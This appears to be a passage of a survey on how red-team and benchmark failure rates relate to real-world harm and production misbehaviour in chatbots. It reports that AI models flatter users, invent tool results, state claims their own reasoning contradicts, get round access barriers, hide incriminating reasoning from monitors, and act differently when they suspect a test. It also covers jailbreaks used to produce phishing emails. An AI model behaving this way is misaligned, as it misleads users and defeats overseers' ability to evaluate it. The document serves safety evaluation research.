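These scores would be easier to interpret alongside a third, measuring how similar the real queries are to each other. People ask chatbots about homework, recipes and broken code, so two random queries might have a similarity score no higher than 0.05. If so, much of the threefold gap would come from the variety of everyday questions rather than from anything specific to the benchmarks.

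Kaur also measured the distance between whole sets of prompts in two ways. AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other (0.014 to 0.022) as from the real queries (0.014 to 0.020). Kaur takes this to mean that each benchmark covers a narrow part of the possible attacks. The distances also suggest that a model's result on one benchmark may not carry over to the other.

Kaur acknowledges that the comparison covers ordinary queries, nearly all of them presumably innocent, so it doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. The resemblance might be very close, as the benchmarks' designers intended. Finding out would require a large collection of hostile prompts from real use, and Kaur knows of no public one.

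### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model far too eager to please. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

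Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated behaviour tests, and a small group of trial users liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style, and none of the release checks tested for flattery. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' approval, and it released the update.

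By Sunday 27 April, the problem was obvious from user feedback and OpenAI's own monitoring. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI doesn't list red teaming among the checks that this update passed. It describes red teaming as a step for its most advanced models and risky new products, so red teaming may not be to blame for this failure. The safety tests that could block a release focused mainly on harm by malicious users. But a model can flatter users who mean no harm, and someone trying to get bomb-making instructions out of it might not notice the flattery.

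Ordinary use also failed to reveal the problem at first. In the small trial, real people used ChatGPT normally, but OpenAI measured whether they liked the replies, and people often like agreement. OpenAI thinks this preference also helped cause the problem, because the update was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI received far more feedback within two days of releasing the model to everyone.

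OpenAI's account doesn't identify anyone whom the update harmed, so an editor at an incident database would have had little evidence to work with. A developer monitoring its own product can see this kind of failure much earlier than a journalist.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its release process. Some of the difference between red-team findings and real-world incidents therefore comes from timing, since testers can look for a failure once users have revealed it.

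### Failures that testers found first

Testers can also find dangers before anyone is known to have exploited them. According to Hoffmann, most attacks on AI systems in the AI Incident Database took place in experiments and caused no real harm. In one, researchers found flaws in Tesla's Autopilot that could make a car accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic. In another, an attack made ChatGPT reveal some of its training data, including people's phone numbers and home addresses. Under their current rules, the database's editors would normally class demonstrations like these as issues, not incidents.

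Waiting for ordinary use to reveal such failures would be a bad plan. Few drivers would come across the Tesla flaw, and the first to do so might be killed before they could report it. People whose phone numbers ChatGPT gave to strangers would probably never find out, so they would not complain.

Red-team findings and incident reports overlap most clearly when criminals use the same methods as testers. Hoffmann describes hackers who use dozens of prompting tricks to get models such as GPT-4 and Claude to write phishing emails and malware. Victims see only the email, so they cannot know that an AI wrote it or that someone first had to get past its guardrails. Hostile prompts may therefore have caused more than the 19 incidents that Li and colleagues attributed to them.

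### How many findings later cause harm?

If most red-team findings eventually led to incidents, the difference between the two records would matter less, because red teams would just be finding the same failures earlier. Measuring how many findings do would require following a fixed set of them for several years and checking which ones led to harm. Existing records make this difficult. For example, Anthropic's red-team dataset isn't linked to the AI Incident Database, so readers can't look up whether a particular attack later led to an incident.

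Software security has better figures because researchers publish flaws in a shared catalogue, where each gets a number known as a CVE. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks attacks on software, counted more than 48,000 new CVEs in 2025, of which attackers had exploited barely 1% by the end of the year. CIO Dive reported that attack code was available for about 10,500, or roughly a fifth, although much of the attack code generated by AI didn't work.

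The 1% is a minimum, since it includes only attacks that someone noticed, and it will grow. In 2025, VulnCheck added 884 flaws of all ages to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that for 320 of them, the first known attack came more than a year after the flaw was published.

Publishing a flaw does not always give advance warning of an attack. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in the first half of 2026, attackers had exploited about 23% on or before the day of publication.

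The same analysis includes flaws that AI helped to find. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings in ordinary software. Only 126 have become published CVEs, and VulnCheck has confirmed that attackers exploited one of them. That is 0.8% of the published flaws, or about 0.004% of all findings. The second percentage makes the danger look tiny, but the 23,000 findings include flaws that attackers may not know about yet.

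These figures are about software, and there are several reasons to doubt that 1% would hold for AI red-team findings. Some suggest a higher share:

- Exploiting a software flaw usually takes working code, while many attacks on chatbots are just text that anyone can copy.
- Developers can often repair a software flaw with a patch. Hoffmann points out that an AI model may have no effective patch, and that a defence against one attack often fails against similar ones.
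- A software flaw usually does damage only when somebody attacks it. A chatbot's wrong answer about a refund can cost a customer money with no attacker involved.

Other differences would lower the share of AI findings known to lead to harm. A red team can record thousands of successes that all exploit one weakness, whereas a software flaw normally gets a single CVE however many ways there are to attack it. Counting every success as a finding would make that share look very small. Software companies also have better tools for spotting attacks than victims of AI-written scams do, so more of the harm from AI findings would go unrecorded.

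A low share could also mean that red teaming is working, because a serious weakness that a red team finds and the developer fixes before release never causes an incident. A developer could check this by listing every finding from one model's red teaming, noting which ones it fixed, and searching production traffic a year later for the rest.

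## How far apart are the two rates, and does one predict the other?

Comparing a test rate properly with an everyday rate requires measuring both for the same model and the same kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI came close to this for GPT-5.4. Depending on the kind of harm, the model gave unsafe replies about 60 to 1,200 times as often on prompts OpenAI had selected for their difficulty as in production traffic. For two other kinds of harm, the model passed every test prompt but still gave unsafe replies in production traffic.

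The figures come from 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed. About 700,000 took place with GPT-5.4 between 12 and 26 March 2026, and the rest came in roughly equal parts from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A grader running on GPT-5 checked the model's last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden content, such as harassment or help with a crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search. To spot these, the grader also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

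For the test rate, the researchers used Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI collects from real conversations in which its earlier models responded badly. These only approximate red teaming, because each is a fixed message that somebody once typed, perhaps with no bad intent, whereas a red teamer invents attacks and changes them when they fail. A skilled red team would probably elicit bad responses more often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average production traffic.

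### Nine pairs of rates

OpenAI has Challenging Prompts for nine of the eleven kinds of forbidden content. For GPT-5.4, the two rates were:

| Kind of unsafe reply | Unsafe share on Challenging Prompts | Unsafe replies per 100,000 in production traffic | Test rate divided by production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | About 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | About 350 |
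| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | About 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | About 280 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | About 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | About 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | About 60 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

No single factor converts one column into the other. The harassment test score is 330 times the real figure. Dividing the other test scores by 330 would predict unsafe sexual content in about 20 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 110. For graphic violence it would predict 51, but the real figure was 14.

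As in the earlier example with 50 hostile conversations, the ratio depends on how often users send difficult messages. If every harassing reply came in answer to a message as hard as the test prompts, on which GPT-5.4 fails 21% of the time, the number of such messages in every 100,000 would be

63.4 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 302,

or about 0.3% of traffic. The same sum gives 0.08% for graphic violence and 1.6% for sexual content. On this reading, the model is worse at handling difficult requests for gore than difficult requests for sexual material, but people make the second kind about 20 times as often.

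That explanation doesn't work for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing. If only messages like the test prompts caused failures, a model that passed the whole test would never fail in production traffic. Users must have drawn out these replies with messages unlike those in the test. The extremism test may also be small, because the scores in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) for four newer models are exactly what four, two, one and one failures out of 53 prompts would produce.

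The ratio also varies between models within one kind of harm. GPT-5.1 gave hateful replies to 15.9% of the Challenging Prompts in that category, and GPT-5.4 to only 5.7%, but their rates in production traffic were almost the same, at 38.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4.

Even if the test can't show how common each harm is, it might still show which harms are most common. It did this fairly well for GPT-5.4. Ranking the nine kinds of harm by test score and by production rate gives similar orders, with a rank correlation of about 0.78, where 1 would mean identical orders. For GPT-5.2, the correlation is only 0.39. Harassment ranked near the top on both measures for both models. Graphic violence ranked second on the test for both models but never higher than fifth in production traffic.

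Production rates also vary over time. Williams and colleagues tracked each model week by week and found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than from one model to the next. Users ask for different things at different times, and OpenAI adjusts a model's standing instructions after release. Any ratio between the two rates therefore depends partly on the weeks in which it was measured.

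### Converting a test score into a forecast

Even without one conversion factor for everything, each kind of harm could have its own reliable conversion. The researchers tried this. For each kind, they had both rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and they fitted a line to the logarithms of the three pairs:

log(production rate) = α × log(test rate) + β.

They then used the formula to predict GPT-5.4's production rate from its test score. Because the fit estimates two constants from three points, one odd result can distort it badly.

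For seven of the nine kinds of harm, the formula's estimate was within a factor of about 2.1 of the real rate. For graphic violence, for example, it gave 12.1 per 100,000, and the real rate was 13.7. Its estimates were much too low for the two kinds on which GPT-5.4 had a perfect test score. It gave 0.7 for non-violent wrongdoing, where the real rate was 11.4, and 0.1 for extremism, where the real rate was 4.6.

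So a test score can help to forecast the everyday rate if the developer has measured both rates on several earlier models and the test still produces some failures. Few people outside a developer have those measurements. The test scores also added little to what the earlier production rates already predicted. For five of the nine kinds of harm, assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often in production traffic as GPT-5.2 had was more accurate than using the formula.

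### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues proposed deployment simulation as a better way to forecast. It works in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
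4. Settle the grading instructions for every kind of misbehaviour, old and new, and count how often each one occurs. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare.

For example, suppose someone exchanged several messages with GPT-5.2 about a tax return. The simulation gives GPT-5.4 the exchange up to the user's last question, including GPT-5.2's earlier answers, and GPT-5.4 writes only the next reply. Because the user can't react to that reply, the simulation can't show a conversation going wrong gradually over many replies from GPT-5.4. The researchers tried simulating several turns in early experiments but found no meaningful improvement in the estimates.

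The main advantage of replaying conversations over using a set of difficult prompts is that nobody has to guess in advance which messages will cause trouble. If one user in a thousand phrases an innocent question in a way that confuses the model, a large enough sample will include such questions at about that rate. The models were also much less likely to show signs of recognising a replayed conversation as a test. The sample still has to be big enough to contain the failure, so the method suits common misbehaviour better than rare disasters.

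### How good were the forecasts?

The researchers compared each new model with the one before it. Three releases and nine kinds of forbidden content gave them 27 changes to predict. The simplest prediction is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common after release.

| Changes to predict | Challenging Prompts right | Simulation right |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 16 (59%) | 20 (74%) |
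| The 13 in which the production rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 7 (54%) | 12 (92%) |

Extremism accounts for much of that gap. All four models had perfect scores on the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change at each of the three releases, and the researchers counted all three predictions as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 17 of 24 changes and the test on 16. The simulation still did better on the large changes, getting nine of ten right to the test's seven. The extremism results fairly count against the prompts, because a test that every model passes is no use for forecasting. But those results don't show that difficult prompts are worse at forecasting than replayed conversations when the prompts still cause some failures.

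The test scores can also change, because OpenAI re-scores its earlier models from time to time. It warns that the models, graders and prompt sets all change. In the study, GPT-5.2 gave unsafe replies to 2.1% of the hate prompts and GPT-5.4 to 5.7%, so the test correctly predicted an increase. But the GPT-5.5 card, which OpenAI published in April, gives 7.3% for GPT-5.2. With that figure, the test would have predicted a decrease, whereas the production rate more than doubled. Using the April scores for every category would reduce the test's correct predictions for the GPT-5.4 release from seven out of nine to five.

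The simulation also gives a rate directly. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates how accurate the forecasts were, since some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, and a forecaster who knew only that would also get a high correlation. On average, forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.75, so a forecast of 20 per 100,000 would usually mean an observed rate between 11 and 35.

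### The forecast that OpenAI registered in advance

Researchers who already know the answer can adjust a method, even without meaning to, until it gives that answer. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts and the tests they would use to judge them on a public site. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but one day before anyone on the team looked at the production results.

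The tests scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed number of failures. They then compared the simulation's average score with those of two alternatives, the formula based on Challenging Prompts and the assumption that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. The table gives the p-value at each stage, which is the chance that the simulation would show an advantage at least this large if it were no better than the alternative.

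| Stage | Against the Challenging Prompts formula | Against assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, 6 March | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| Improved simulation, 20 April | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| After the researchers corrected two errors | 0.047 | 0.66 |

The two errors were a mistake in calculating the Challenging Prompts estimates and a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2, 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both had made the simulation look better than it was. The corrected p-value, 0.047, is just under 0.05, the usual threshold for good evidence. Williams and colleagues advise against treating it as confirmation, because they found and corrected the errors after seeing the results.

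The comparison with "no change" is more damaging. A method that needs hundreds of thousands of replayed conversations did not, on average, beat copying last time's figure. Some of the individual forecasts explain why:

| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
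| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what the model's own reasoning contradicts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

The simulation's forecast was very accurate for the first row. Invented tool results became three times as common, and a developer who assumed no change would not have expected this. The forecast for the last row was badly wrong, since it predicted that the rate would halve and the rate rose by a fifth. The scoring method gives most weight to common misbehaviour, so a few large errors like this one cancelled out the successes.

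Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation predicted better than assuming no change for eight of the eleven kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. This is not very surprising, since assuming no change works well when little changes. A developer preparing a release doesn't know which group each kind of misbehaviour will fall into. The simulation is probably most useful for identifying the few rates that are about to jump.

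OpenAI also ran the study on its own models, chose the 20 categories and used its own graders. Public registration protects against some of the risks in that arrangement, and the researchers reported results that were awkward for them, but registration doesn't protect against a faulty grader. The same grader produced both the forecast and the observed rate, so if it missed half of all harassment, it would miss half in both and the forecast would still look accurate. False alarms could also inflate both rates. Wrongly flagging one harmless reply in 2,000 would add about 50 per 100,000, most of the observed rate for harassment.

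OpenAI found an error of this sort in its Challenging Prompts. GPT-5.5 appeared to give hateful replies to 13.2% of the hate prompts, much higher than GPT-5.4's rate. Staff traced the score to requests to translate text that contained forbidden content, and translating such text doesn't break OpenAI's rules.

### Calculator hacking

The study's worst forecast was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had carried out a search. A user could easily believe that the answer rests on a source the model never looked up. Red teamers would probably not have thought to test for this behaviour.

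The habit first appeared with GPT-5.1, and it was the only important new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the GPT-5 series. Challenging Prompts could not have revealed it, because a test made of past failures contains no examples of a new one. When the researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, they found that their automated audit would have caught the habit in advance. They regard this as limited evidence, because it covers one fairly common behaviour and was obtained in hindsight.

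Forecasting how often the habit would occur was much harder. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation had predicted a large improvement, but the rate tripled.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers tested two possible causes separately. They first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfectly realistic simulation should have given the same rates as production traffic, so any difference must come from the simulated conditions. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's users with its replies to conversations from its own users, which isolates the effect of a change in what people ask.

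The simulated conditions caused most of the largest errors. Without that problem, the worst forecast for any kind of misbehaviour would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since fixed this. This is encouraging for the method because engineers can correct software errors, whereas they can't prevent users from changing what they ask. But the fix won't be confirmed until a later forecast of a tool-related behaviour proves accurate.

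### Simulating agents

Agents are even harder to simulate because they change their surroundings as they work, for example by editing files and sending requests to other computers, and a typical task can involve hundreds of such actions. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would risk causing the damage being forecast.

The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's programming agent. When the unreleased model asked to run a command, the second model wrote a plausible response. The researchers gave the second model the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

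To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers had another model compare a real ending and a simulated ending to the same task and pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Realistic endings don't guarantee accurate rates of misaligned behaviour, but when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own tasks, the simulated rates were close to those in the real records.

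OpenAI used the same approach for its current flagship model. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both deliberately difficult tests and simulated work:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a warning or an access barrier, in a test | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits target during very hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |
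| More serious misaligned behaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | Baseline | About 53% fewer flags |

Astra did better on all three measurements, so here the tests predicted the direction of the change, but they greatly exaggerated its size. Someone who looked only at the hacking exercises might expect the problem to vanish, while the simulation suggests that it roughly halved from a level that OpenAI describes as very low.

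The true reduction may be less than half. The grader judged the simulated tasks by reading each model's chain of thought, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, so the grader may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI also says that its own staff's use of the model is a poor guide to how outside customers will use it.

### What happened to the later forecasts

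In a forum post about the study, Williams and colleagues wrote that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses", meaning that tests should make predictions that are checked after release. They described their method as a complement to red teaming and other tests, not a replacement.

Before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 56 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. On the Challenging Prompts for harassment, 17.8% of replies were unsafe, about 320 times the forecast rate and close to the ratio for GPT-5.4. By July, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that GPT-5.5's real rates were no longer comparable with the forecasts. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI acknowledges that it could not fairly validate the forecasts and promises to make validation a priority for future models.

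Because of that change, comparing the April and July forecasts directly can be misleading. The July forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000, less than a sixth of the April forecast for GPT-5.5. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the July method, it found no significant difference between them on harassment, so most of the apparent improvement must come from the new method of measurement.

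For Sol, the difficult prompts and the simulation also disagreed about where the model had become worse:

- On the Challenging Prompts for gore, the unsafe share rose from 20.0% for GPT-5.5 to 29.2%. The simulation showed no statistically significant change.
- On the prompts for sexual content, the unsafe share fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%. The simulation forecast an increase of about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

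The gore result may involve very few prompts. All seven models' scores in that row are consistent with a test of 65 prompts, which would make the increase only six more failures. The forecast for sexual content is also uncertain. OpenAI tested many categories without adjusting for the number of comparisons, and used a lenient threshold under which one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

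The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the move from difficult prompts to production traffic, arguing that it matters little if a determined user can extract hateful statements that are rare in practice. This argument applies better to hate speech and gore than to help with weapons, which OpenAI still tests separately with human experts and automated attackers.

### WildChat, a public substitute

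Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's recent conversations, so outside researchers who wanted to check the company's forecasts would need another source of ordinary messages. The most obvious candidate is WildChat, a collection of anonymised transcripts from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and agreed to have their conversations published.

Williams and colleagues picked 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. They graded the replies as before and compared the rates with those in ChatGPT's production traffic:

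| Source of the replayed conversations | Average error in the forecast rate |
|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT traffic | 1.75 times |
| WildChat | 2.44 times |

WildChat did worse, as the researchers expected, but the gap was small for a collection two or three years old. For a given pair of the models, the WildChat replies correctly predicted which would misbehave more often about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is enough to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to tell which of two similar models is safer.

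Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's full chain of thought, which the grader reads to detect dishonesty, because developers don't normally publish it. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error across the nine kinds of misalignment rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1. The difference was not statistically significant, so an outside auditor may lose only a little accuracy.

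Anyone can run WildChat conversations through another company's model, so researchers could in principle use them to compare developers, but there is little evidence that the comparison would be fair. Williams and colleagues checked WildChat only against ChatGPT, the product it came from. They acknowledge that it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of others, and encourage other developers to run the same check on their own traffic. They also did not test whether such a collection would work for agents, and chats from 2023 include few of the kinds of tasks that people now give agents.

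### One model, many rates

The OpenAI figures concern one product. A more general argument holds that no test of a model by itself can establish how a product that uses the model will behave. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a product as

B = f(M, S, C),

where *M* is the trained model, *S* is everything that the developer puts around it, such as instructions, memory and tools, and *C* is the setting, including who uses the product and who supervises it. Knowing *M* is not enough to work out *B* unless *S* and *C* are fixed or make no difference.

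Their example is a tool that advises doctors. One hospital passes each question straight to the model, while another requires the same model to ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When a doctor asks whether two drugs interact, the first tool answers at once and the second asks for the missing facts. Any test of the model alone gives both tools the same score, although the second is clearly safer.

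Vishwarupe and colleagues tested part of this argument with three models and four sets of instructions. Trained coders scored 180 transcripts without knowing which instructions the model had received. Among other things, they scored how well each reply helped the user to check it, on a scale from 0 to 2. Instructions designed to encourage this raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. The same instructions made no difference to GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 throughout. So a developer can't assume that instructions that worked when tested on one model will work on another.

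The experiment is small, and it concerns how easy answers are to check, not how often they are unsafe. The Astra report contains a closer match to the subject. OpenAI gave its models realistic office tasks full of traps, such as ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, and counted how often something went wrong, for example a payment that nobody had authorised. It ran the tasks with and without a written policy on when a model must stop and ask the user's permission:

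| Model | Tasks with a bad outcome, without the policy | Tasks with a bad outcome, with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved the rate for Luna and Sol but barely affected Astra. It also reversed the order of Luna and Sol, although the gap between them is small enough to be due to chance.

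The formula proves less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that a test of a model can't determine how a product will behave, but the test could still help forecast that behaviour. Blood pressure, for example, doesn't determine whether a patient will have a stroke, but it helps doctors estimate the risk. OpenAI's results suggest that model tests are somewhat useful for predicting some kinds of harm and useless for others.

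Vishwarupe and colleagues consider the objection that companies already measure their products directly. They reply that companies mostly track metrics such as clicks and repeat visits, which show whether a product serves the company but not whether it serves the user. Williams and colleagues are a partial exception because they measured misbehaviour in live traffic. Deployment simulation also partly answers the argument because it takes its users and their requests from a real product.

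It takes them from that product only, however, so the study's rates don't directly measure failures in an assistant that a hospital, bank or shop builds on GPT-5.4. Such an organisation has its own instructions and users, and therefore its own failure rate. Before switching to a new model, it could test the model by replaying its own past conversations, and it would need to repeat the test whenever it rewrote the instructions.

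## Do models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested?

Some models do, and the change can make their behaviour safer or less safe. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. Replaying real conversations avoids most of the problem, but red teams write their own material, which a model may recognise as a test.

Red teams usually find a higher failure rate than occurs in ordinary use because their prompts are hostile, but evaluation awareness can lower the rate they find. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test may give in to a real attacker more often than it gave in to the red team. Requests that the model refused in testing could then lead to incidents.

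Suppose that a model gives in to 30% of the hostile requests it takes to be genuine and 10% of those it recognises as tests. (These numbers are invented.) If it recognises half of a red team's requests, the attack success rate is

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%.

In the earlier example, 50 hostile conversations at a 20% failure rate produced 10 failures. If the model takes all 50 to be genuine, it will fail 15 times instead.

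More generally,

real attackers' success rate − red team's success rate = (*s* − *r*) × *d*,

where *s* is the share of the red team's requests that the model recognises as tests, *r* is the share of real attacks that it mistakes for tests, and *d* is how far recognition lowers its failure rate. In the example, the gap is (0.5 − 0) × 20, or 10 percentage points. There is no gap if the model suspects real attackers as often as it suspects testers, or if its suspicions make no difference to what it does. If recognition makes the model behave worse, *d* is negative and the red team overstates the danger.

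### How often models recognise tests

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) credits the term "evaluation awareness" to a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues. Needham's team had models read transcripts and say whether each came from a test or from real use. The leading models did much better than chance, and they could also distinguish tests of ability from tests of safety.

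Williams and colleagues used this method and two others on GPT-5.2 in their July 2026 paper. GPT-5.2 wrote the replies in every condition, and separate copies of it looked for signs of awareness. They measured:

- **Detection.** A detector reads a whole transcript and decides whether it came from a test or from production traffic.
- **Spoken awareness.** A monitor reads the model's chain of thought and checks whether the model explicitly reasons that someone is testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
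- **Metagaming.** A second monitor looks for any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model.

The term "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applies the term to models. A model that follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying is metagaming, even if it has no belief about whether it is being tested.

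| Measure | Tests | Production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 98.9% to 100%, for every kind of test | 5.38% |
| Spoken awareness | 1.2% to 26.8%, for alignment tests | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 62% to 76%, for alignment tests | 0.12% |

Replayed conversations gave rates within a factor of 2.6 of production traffic on all three measures.

The detection figures show that GPT-5.2 can identify a test when asked, but they don't show that it was thinking about whether it was being tested while it replied. The detector also read the finished exchange, whereas the model had to act before the end. The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mostly on obvious clues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py, which a red team could remove.

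Metagaming is better evidence of what the model was thinking about at the time. It was much rarer in some tests of ability, at 0.84% in one group, and the monitor found no stated awareness of being tested in them. The high rates come from alignment tests, whose results matter most here.

Rates of test awareness from different laboratories are hard to compare because they depend on the test used. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 simulated work as a research assistant at an AI company. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without a chain of thought and 17.1% with one. Neo Research, using its own measure, gave Opus 4.5 a score of nearly 80%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

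Models can also register a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues built probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity, for six openly available models. Given one prompt from a test and one from a real conversation, the best probe for each model identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time. But when the models answered questions designed to measure honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's replies did not mention being tested. Models were hardly more likely to mention a test on the prompts that the probes rated most test-like.

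### Awareness and refusal

Models often refuse more when they mention a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 55 harmful requests 500 times each. They chose the requests that produced the most awareness of being tested, so the shares below don't describe harmful requests in general.

| What the model's reasoning mentioned | Share of runs | Refused |
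|---|---|---|
| No test | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of its abilities | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of its safety | 10.9% | 79.8% |

The remaining runs mentioned both kinds of test, mentioned a test without specifying the kind, or were too short to grade.

Even if the worst requests look most like tests and also get the most refusals, that doesn't seem to explain much of the difference, which remains large, at 73.6% against 38.8%, when each request counts equally. But something else could still cause both the refusal and the remark about a test. In some runs, for instance, the model may start to treat a request as suspicious, then refuse it and question who is asking.

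Zhuang and Aranguri tried to settle this question by inserting sentences about a test into the model's reasoning. Their paper reports in one place that sentences about safety tests made the model comply more, and in another that they made it refuse more. The experiment can't be used as evidence until someone resolves this contradiction.

### Experiments that changed awareness

Better evidence comes from a 2025 anti-scheming study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. It tested OpenAI's o3, which occasionally wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" in its chain of thought. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that this reasoning affected how often o3 misbehaved.

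Anthropic has studied this question by steering models, which means strengthening or weakening a concept in a model's internal activity while it runs. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes a steering experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal signal for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more.

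Anthropic repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6 and found a smaller effect. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from whoever set the model up, but had limited effects on other tests. Anthropic offered two possible explanations. The model might help with misuse more often in real use than the tests suggested. Or considering whether it is being tested might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as cautious with a real criminal. Under the second explanation, *r* in the formula above would be about as large as *s*, and the red team's rate would need no correction.

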